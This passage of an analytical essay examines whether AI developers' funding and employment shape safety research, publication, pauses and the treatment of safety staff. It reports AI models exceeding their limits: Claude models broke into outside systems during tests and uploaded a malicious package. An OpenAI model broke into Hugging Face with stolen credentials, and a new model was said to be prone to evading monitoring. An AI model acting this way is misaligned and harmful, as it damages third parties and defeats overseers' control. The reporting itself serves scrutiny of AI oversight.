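The objection to pooling is that it removes a recipient's dependence on one company but not on the industry. The Council for Tobacco Research was a pooled fund too. Its members competed to sell cigarettes, but none of them wanted research to show that cigarettes caused cancer. A levy therefore needs a board that developers can't appoint and income that they can't cut off. That requires a law, and developers could lobby over its details.

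Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, has proposed that governments license "independent verification organisations" to test whether developers meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, fears that without government oversight, evaluators would come to depend on big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". The idea is part of the FRONTIER Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in Congress in July 2026. California's governor has signed two laws on such organisations, one of which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both laws.

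A licence alone may not solve the problem Freedman describes. If developers can choose among licensed verifiers, lenient ones will tend to win more business, and the government would have to notice the leniency and withdraw their licences. It would be safer for an agency to assign each developer a verifier and pay the verifier from a common fund. The developer then couldn't replace a verifier whose findings it disliked.

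But letting the government assign auditors gives it a great deal of influence, and a government may not want strict audits. Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and doesn't want to hold back the industry's growth. The supply of auditors is also small (METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff), so an agency might have few qualified people to assign. Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that even a good audit may change little unless somebody can act on a bad result, for instance by stopping a release.

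Philanthropy could fund safety research without money from developers or governments. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. The researchers call sustained funding from outside the industry the most valuable structural change available, and think donors could pay for an international monitoring body now. The body could do some of its work without developers' permission, such as collecting the conversations with AI systems that users post online and checking them for signs of deception.

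Money with no connection to developers is hard to find, however, because some of the field's main donors invested early in Anthropic. Donors without such ties could still stop giving if their interests changed. Bollinger and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the most revealing traces, such as companies' internal logs, are not public, so independently funded researchers would still depend on companies for access.

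## Does developers' money change what is studied and published?

Company money can change what researchers conclude, which questions they take up, and which results outsiders get to read. Medicine has much better evidence on all three than AI does, because companies, universities and governments have tested drugs for decades.

### Conclusions

The best-known evidence on sponsorship bias comes from drugs and medical devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, covered 75 papers comparing manufacturers' studies with studies funded by others. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60% of other studies found that a treatment worked, for example, about 76% of sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first figure as moderate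 quality and for the second as low. They had too few papers on side effects to draw a useful conclusion.

Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (hiding who is getting the real treatment), so careless methods don't explain the gap. But the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their results less often.

A sponsor can also get a good result by choosing an easy comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can't show that a rival's drug is better, even if it is run honestly. Companies may also pay for trials mainly when they already expect a drug to work, which would raise their success rate without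 any bias.

A second funder may reduce a sponsor's influence on results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than for trials in general, because doctors are more likely to cite trials of treatments that work.

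Research on sugary drinks gives a more direct comparison, because the reviewers were summarising much of the same evidence. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) examined 18 conclusions from 17 reviews of whether the drinks cause weight gain. Two researchers classified the conclusions without knowing who had paid. Reviewers with ties to food companies found no clear link in five of their six conclusions, compared with two of 12 for the other reviewers. That is five times as often, although with so few reviews the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 19.

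Food companies had directly funded four of the reviews, and three of those four included a statement that the company had played no part in selecting or interpreting the studies. AI developers give similar assurances about some of their grants. These may well be true, but a company doesn't need to interfere if it already knows what a reviewer thinks.

Sponsorship doesn't always push results in the same direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs, in which researchers without industry money reported larger effects. One plausible reason is that overly optimistic animal results can lead a company to waste money on human trials. An AI developer may similarly want accurate safety tests for its own use, whatever it later tells the public.

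Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for AI safety. It would be hard to do because it is less clear than in a drug trial which result suits the sponsor. A paper showing that a model deceives its users, for example, embarrasses the developer but also helps its safety team ask for a larger budget.

Some related evidence comes from social media companies. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* compares the statistical tests in several studies by Meta, which owns Facebook. When Meta studied whether its products improved well-being, it used an unusually lenient threshold for statistical significance. When Meta and outside academics studied possible harms to the 2020 American election, they used a strict one. They estimated that leaving Facebook reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%, but judged this not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The result would have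 been significant under the threshold Meta used for benefits. The correction was good practice, but a company will tend to look good if it tests for harms more strictly than for benefits.

### Topics

Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, searched different fields for evidence that companies influence which questions researchers study. They found 36 articles, 19 of which showed that companies favoured research on things they could sell (University of Sydney, 2018). In another study by Fabbri, 40% of the projects that food companies sponsored dealt with lack of exercise, and only 10% with highly processed food.

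A company can fund researchers whose methods already suit it, which Holman and Bruner call industrial selection. This has happened in heart medicine. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* recounts how drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. Many of those scientists then rose to prominence.

Access to data can have the same effect as money. For the research on the 2020 election, Meta worked with two lead academics who already had ties to the company, and every experiment needed Meta's approval. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". Researchers a company selects get data their colleagues can't, which helps them publish in leading journals. Early access to an unreleased AI model could give a safety researcher a similar advantage.

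*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared AI research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. They kept the papers that contained words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", which were about half of the total. An OpenAI model then judged from the titles and abstracts which of these concerned safety or reliability, leaving 1,178 papers.

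The model put each of these papers into one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- risks after release
- ethics and bias
- the safety of AI agents
- interpretability
- policy
- privacy and security

When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got credit for its share of them.

The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly of models before release, while universities produced much more of the influential work on ethics and bias. But safety as a whole made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%). The companies' work was also cited more, about 120,000 times compared with 79,000 for the universities, despite coming from fewer than half as many papers.

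Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for keywords linked to risks in everyday use. The keywords appeared in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The table gives their counts, adjusted for authorship, and percentages calculated from each group's total.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
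| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Effects on behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

The overall gap between the two groups comes mostly from medicine and misinformation. Accuracy, which paying customers care about, made up twice as large a share of the companies' papers as of the other group's. The shares for flattery and persuasion were almost the same. Neither group had a paper on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, so company money can't be the only reason these topics were missing from both.

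The method probably missed some relevant company work. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model. A keyword search also misses papers that use other words. The rule of one category per paper put several papers on flattery under alignment, although the separate keyword search should have caught most of them.

Even a perfect count wouldn't show that money caused the difference in topics. People who want to work on alignment may choose to join a developer, while those interested in medical uses may stay near a university hospital. Developers can also test unreleased models, which most professors can't. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a belief in existential risk. Someone who holds that belief would probably study alignment whatever the salary.

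The universities are also a flawed comparison group, because many of their AI researchers have had company grants. A better study would compare the same researchers' work before and after they took a developer's money, with similar researchers who never did as a control group. Another would measure how research topics changed when a company suddenly started or stopped a grant programme.

### Safety scores that track general ability

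Topic counts also depend on what researchers call safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word to mean presenting ordinary improvements in AI as progress on safety. They examined whether safety benchmarks, standard tests that score each model, measure anything beyond how capable the model is.

First they combined 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into one capabilities score. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of tests on which models differ most. For 26 chat models, this single score accounted for 71% of the variation in results. They then compared the order in which the two scores ranked the models:

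capabilities correlation = rank correlation between capabilities score and safety score

A correlation of 100% means that both scores rank the models in the same order, and −100% means that the orders are opposite. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so a safety benchmark with a correlation that high adds little new information.

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability. The correlation was 82% for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement in everyday situations, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore raise either score by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. More capable models scored worse on other benchmarks, because they flattered users more (a correlation of −67%) and knew more that could help someone make a biological weapon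 (−87.5%).

An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit. But that improvement is a poor reason to credit the safety team, or to fund work on a problem that is likely to shrink anyway.

Ren and colleagues suggest that companies safetywash to look responsible, especially under public pressure. They also blame researchers who present their work as safety to win grants, and a habit of counting anything by a well-known safety team as safety research. Only the first explanation depends on developers, and philanthropic money could encourage the other two just as easily.

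Later work supports the general warning but makes the test harder to apply. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, which asks a model to identify unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. R-Judge's headline score had a 76% correlation with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that models correctly judged harmless had a correlation of only 16%. That second correlation was 85% when the researchers had tested only nine models, so small samples can be very misleading. The headline score is also flawed because a program that called every record unsafe would get 0.69 out of 1, a higher score than five of the 21 models tested got.

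Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that safety benchmarks supposedly on the same subject often ranked models quite differently. They also examined BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other tests of bias. Yet BBQ is often the only bias score that companies publish with a new model.

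Companies helped pay for this criticism of their own reporting. Several of Desai's co-authors work at Microsoft Research, and another has received support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

### What companies release

A company can let its researchers choose their topics and conclusions and still decide which findings to publish. Exxon's scientists made accurate predictions of global warming in the late 1970s, but the company did not disclose them.

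In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing.

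These rules covered AI research in general, and the main motive seems to have been to keep ideas from competitors, which people worried about an AI race might welcome. But Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models. The public has more reason to object to that. DeepMind reportedly held back work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models too, so protecting Google's image can't be the whole explanation.

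In Strauss and colleagues' data, DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Several universities also published less, so company policy may not explain all of the fall.

In December 2025, four people told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes the report and OpenAI's reply that it had only widened the team's scope. Tom Cunningham, who left and went to work for METR, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

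Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. The economists' case rests mostly on anonymous accounts, and it concerns research on jobs rather than on dangerous models. It still matters for safety research, because the same employer decides whether to release both kinds of work.

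Readers can also be misled when research is published without disclosing who funded it. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch AI did not say so publicly until December, when OpenAI announced a strong result on the benchmark for its new model, o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI later said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have negotiated harder. People judging the result needed to know about the arrangement, though the arrangement doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

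### When companies publish bad news

Developers do publish findings that embarrass them. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

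Anthropic's researchers have also published findings that are awkward for the company, which relies on training models on human preferences. Some of their work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so this training can make sycophancy worse.

When developers publish findings that damage them, that is good evidence that they don't suppress everything unfavourable, but much weaker evidence of how often they do suppress such findings. If one developer made ten damaging findings in a year and withheld two, while another made 200 and withheld 192, outsiders would see eight from each.

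Developers may also publish the findings that are easier to admit. Anthropic's models had entered other people's systems, so somebody else might have revealed the incidents first. A company can more easily stay silent about an internal test that outsiders don't know about. It can also disclose a problem once it has a remedy and withhold one that would delay a release. Even when outside evaluators write the report, a developer may redact parts of it.

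The same difficulty applies to favorable findings. Facebook employees published a paper showing that hate speech had fallen after the company banned several important accounts. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* points out that Facebook had surely tried other measures before, but mentions no published study of one that failed. Without published results from the failures, people outside the company can't tell whether the success was typical or lucky.

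A company can also avoid a damaging result by never looking for it. Four Meta employees told Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children who used its virtual reality headsets. They also said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta said it would have deleted such data only to protect children's privacy. If the employees' account is right, even a complete archive of Meta's research would understate the danger to children.

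Medicine deals with part of this problem through trial registries, in which researchers publicly describe a study before they run it. Anyone can then check which studies never reported results. A registry of safety tests would let outsiders do the same for AI, but a developer could run a test privately first and register it only if it liked the result. To prevent that, someone independent would have to compare the registry with the company's records of its experiments.

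## Have safety staff changed what their employers decide?

A company can let its safety staff publish whatever they like and still ignore them when it decides what to build and sell. To judge their effect on a decision, we need to know who made it, what happened just before it, what the company gave up by it and whether the company could reverse it at will. Outsiders see only some of the cases. If a researcher privately talks a manager out of a bad idea, nobody outside the company hears of it, whereas the closure of a safety team makes the news. But companies also like to publicise their own caution, so the known cases could make safety staff look either less or more influential than they are.

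### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever led it with the safety researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years, which put safety work in direct competition with products for the same chips.

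Fortune later reported that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Leike resigned in May 2024, complaining that his team had been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI closed the team. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, the company said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research.

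OpenAI may be right that researchers who sit with the people building a product influence it more than a separate team would. But a separate team can notice when it doesn't get its share of computing power, while a cut in work that many teams share is much harder to notice. The promised amount would also become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the total grew. If the total quadrupled after July 2023, a fifth of the original amount would be only 5% of the new total.

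Six months before the closure, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever had reportedly compiled 20 examples of Altman misleading executives. But 95% of the staff, apparently not including Leike, signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, who returned within days.

Employees can overturn even a board's decision when nearly all of them threaten to leave, but the safety researchers were far fewer. Transformer counted eight safety-minded people who had recently left, two of whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for allegedly leaking information. The company kept training models without them. It lost some experienced researchers and suffered some embarrassment by closing the team, but nobody outside the company could make it keep its promise.

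### Later closures at OpenAI

OpenAI later broke up other safety teams. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AI as capable as people, resigned, and OpenAI moved his team into other departments. It had already reassigned the head of its Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, and his successor had left the post by April 2025. OpenAI told Obsolete that several teams now shared the work and that a staff committee oversaw it. A former employee said that even people inside the company struggled to tell what OpenAI had promised and whether anyone had done it.

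In February 2026 OpenAI ended its Mission Alignment team, about half a dozen people. It had set up the team in 2024, mainly to explain the company's mission to staff and the public. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became chief futurist, and the others moved to different teams. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation, which may well be right, because the team's main job wasn't to test models or approve releases. OpenAI lost very little by closing the team and could recreate it at any time. The closure is much weaker evidence than the end of Superalignment, a team to which OpenAI had promised a scarce resource that it didn't deliver.

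### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is harder to count as a defeat for safety staff, because one of them, Holden Karnofsky, led it. The first version, from 2023, required Anthropic to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Many people read this as a promise to stop even if no other developer did. The new version drops that promise. It separates the precautions Anthropic will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it requires regular public reports on risk.

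No single accident or resignation seems to have prompted the change. Karnofsky thought that strict promises worked badly and that pausing alone would help less careful rivals. Critics such as Oliver Habryka thought a promise the company could cancel was worth little.

The critics have the stronger argument about the promise's value to outsiders. It had restricted Anthropic little while its models were weak, and the company withdrew it as they were becoming dangerous enough for it to matter. But this doesn't show that commercial staff overruled safety staff. People who were equally afraid of AI disagreed about whether the promise was useful, and the side that worked at the company got its way. Anthropic gave up some credibility but no revenue. It could restore the promise at any time, but after February few people would rely on it.

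### Delays before the incidents of 2026

In the clearest known case of safety staff changing a decision, the result was a short delay. In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he told the team to take the time it needed for tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting.

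In this case, the staff raised a concern and the chief executive acted on it without a public scandal to push him. The safety framework also helped, because it already called for weakening a model or postponing its release if the model needed stronger safeguards than it had. But the delay lasted about a week and the tests produced the result the company wanted, so nobody knows what Amodei would have done if the result had been bad and the repair had taken six months.

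A later delay was much longer. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The company had called the model too dangerous for the public. It could hardly have judged this without people who test models for dangerous abilities, so its safety staff probably deserve some of the credit. Amodei's estimate of the lost lead is not neutral, however, because he was defending his record.

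### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion a week earlier. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. On 18 August, four weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

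The second pause was broader. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

The incidents were the main cause of both pauses. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had been training models in much the same way despite general warnings from its own researchers. Safety staff probably still influenced how the company responded, since companies respond to such events differently. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, but Google didn't disclose this until September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

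OpenAI decided for itself when to end both pauses, so they were fully reversible. It lost 11 days of work on its best models in the September pause. Some of the changes that followed may last longer. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company has built a central system that can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The system makes the next pause less disruptive and easier to order, which could matter more than the 11 days.

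On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reported that the company's researchers had voiced safety concerns and that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's ability against unauthorised behaviour. This is the best evidence that safety concerns from OpenAI's own staff have delayed a product. But managers had unusually strong reasons to listen, because the company had just had two serious incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had drawn enormous public attention that month.

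### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that developers should slow down. He announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, wrote that this pause will last until Anthropic has better filters against misuse.

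The third measure is a two-week waiting period each time Anthropic trains a model more advanced than any before it. During those two weeks, the company will not use the model to help build more capable successors, though it may still use it for safety and security work.

Amodei said that no incident had caused the training delay. Anthropic wanted to improve its models' alignment and make their weights, the numbers that determine how they work, harder to steal. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

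The staff moves may be the most convincing sign that Anthropic gave something up, because good engineers are scarce and rivals are trying to hire them. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches pointed out that the stock was joining a major index at the close of trading, which forces some funds to buy it, so the rise is a poor measure of what investors thought of the delay.

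Tech Trenches also objected, more seriously, that outsiders can't check the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start. One reader of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and was using its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another thought a fake pause would be too risky, because an employee would expose it.

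Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic had told prospective investors about it on 26 October in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. But the delay didn't hold up products already on the way. The company released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei announced the pause in general releases.

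All three measures are voluntary, and Parekh noted that Amodei presents them as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore end any of them at any time, though it would have to explain itself after announcing them so publicly. Amodei has also said the company will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied in January.

### How much time the measures buy

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he said the group had modelled a six-week delay to one pretraining run while the rest of Anthropic's research and development continued. He thought the result was slightly too low.

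A six-week delay to pretraining can set research back by only a few days because researchers keep running experiments with the models they have. When pretraining starts, they can use what they learned. If, hypothetically, a new model would let researchers get 6% more done each day than the old one, going without it for 42 days would lose them about two and a half days of progress.

The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply repeatedly. Lifland estimated how it would affect the arrival of AI that fully automates AI research and of AI that can do nearly all office work. He assumed that Anthropic would keep the rule throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) examines the arrival of superintelligence instead. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates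 the effect of a much stronger measure, a limit on the share of computing power that companies may spend on making AI more capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to automated office work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
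| 60–90 day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months to automated AI research, 3.5–5 months to automated office work | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year to the point where AI progress speeds up sharply | Larsen and Dean |

The estimates agree reasonably well, but they aren't independent. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Larsen and Dean published theirs on the group's website. If the model overestimates how fast AI can improve itself, all the estimates could be wrong. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, so he is not a disinterested critic, although he welcomed the waiting period and called the essay a step in the right direction.

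The figure of two to three days also leaves out Anthropic's stated reason for the delay. If the company uses the six weeks to stop thieves from copying its next model, the public benefits even if the model arrives almost as soon. Anthropic can also lose six weeks of sales to a rival while the world gains only a few days, so the delay could constrain the company and still do very little to slow AI down.

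### Staff, incidents and outside pressure

It is hard to say how much Anthropic's safety staff contributed to the November measures. Amodei has worked on AI risk since before he founded the company, so he may have needed little persuading. The staff's work probably showed him where alignment and security fell short. But model weights are the company's most valuable property, so even a developer with no interest in safety would have some reason to protect them.

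The prospectus disclosed the delay before METR published its finding, on 5 November, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so the publication cannot have caused the delay. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) called this finding the most influential new evidence. Anthropic may have known earlier what METR was finding, because METR's researchers had been inside the company since August.

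The safety framework doesn't seem to have forced the delay either. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the same report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its policy's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. By then Anthropic had already decided to wait. So nine months after dropping its promise to pause alone, the company held back a training run alone because its safeguards weren't good enough. Karnofsky can cite this as evidence that a company can be cautious without a strict promise. Habryka's objection still applies, since Anthropic decided when to pause and can decide when to resume.

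Outside pressure had built up well before the decision. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun described how public anger about data centres had merged over the summer with fear of AI agents that escape control. The company also had less to lose by waiting, because its closest rivals had slowed too. One of StanislavKrym's readers noted that OpenAI had recently lost about as much time to its own safety problems, and thought that Chinese developers were falling behind.

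Amodei believes that safety-minded people also influence companies they never join. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but worried that applicants might cite whatever practice they thought would help them fit in at Anthropic. If Amodei is right, researchers have influence while developers compete to hire them, and may lose some of it once they accept a job.

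OpenAI's record suggests that safety staff have more influence when the company is already in trouble. In 2024 the leaders of its Superalignment team couldn't get the computing power the company had promised them, even by resigning. In September 2026, after two serious incidents and with the public watching, OpenAI held back a finished model when its researchers raised concerns about it. Feminists inside the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission similarly had more success in the 1960s once an outside group could embarrass the agency.

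Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the main exception, since the warning came from inside the company and no public incident preceded it. Its delay was also the shortest. The longer delays had mixed causes, and no developer in these cases permanently abandoned a model it wanted to sell.

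## Can employed researchers criticise the company that pays them?

Researchers who lose an argument inside an AI developer can keep objecting, leave, or say nothing more. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He called leaving "exit" and trying to change an organisation from within "voice". Loyalty makes people try voice for longer before they leave. Hirschman thought the possibility of exit gives voice much of its force. But he also saw that people who fear what an organisation might do can feel bound to stay, like the ten worried employees in Shlegeris's essay. Managers can then treat such a person as the official dissenter, expecting their objections without acting on them.

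A developer can therefore weaken the critics it employs by punishing voice or by making exit expensive. OpenAI has faced accusations of both.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak studied whether people can catch a misbehaving model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of the outside evaluator Apollo Research, worked on the same problem and on tests of alignment. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Korbak and Balesni had both helped investigate July's break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently, as Forlini reported in *Controversy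 swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

All three had publicly voiced alarm while they worked there, in posts that Mowshowitz collected. Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Wang warned about rushing towards self-improving AI. Korbak wrote, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so.

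Korbak had also warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) raised the same concern, asking OpenAI why it had released its new model, Astra, despite acknowledging that it would be harder to monitor and more likely to try to evade monitoring.

The three researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for their dismissal. Korbak said the company told him, though never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express reproduced. He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question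 the company's commitment to safety*. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email.

The researchers answered on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni explained that the executive had given Wang access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been seeking commitments from several companies to keep their models monitorable. He had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three denied leaking information about Astra's design to The Information, a technology news site.

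The letter also contains a partial concession, that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was going on. Korbak says he tried to follow the rules as they stood. He may have done so and still shared something a manager thought he shouldn't have.

OpenAI first accused the three of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*. After the letter, the company added that it had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it forgives mistakes made in good faith.

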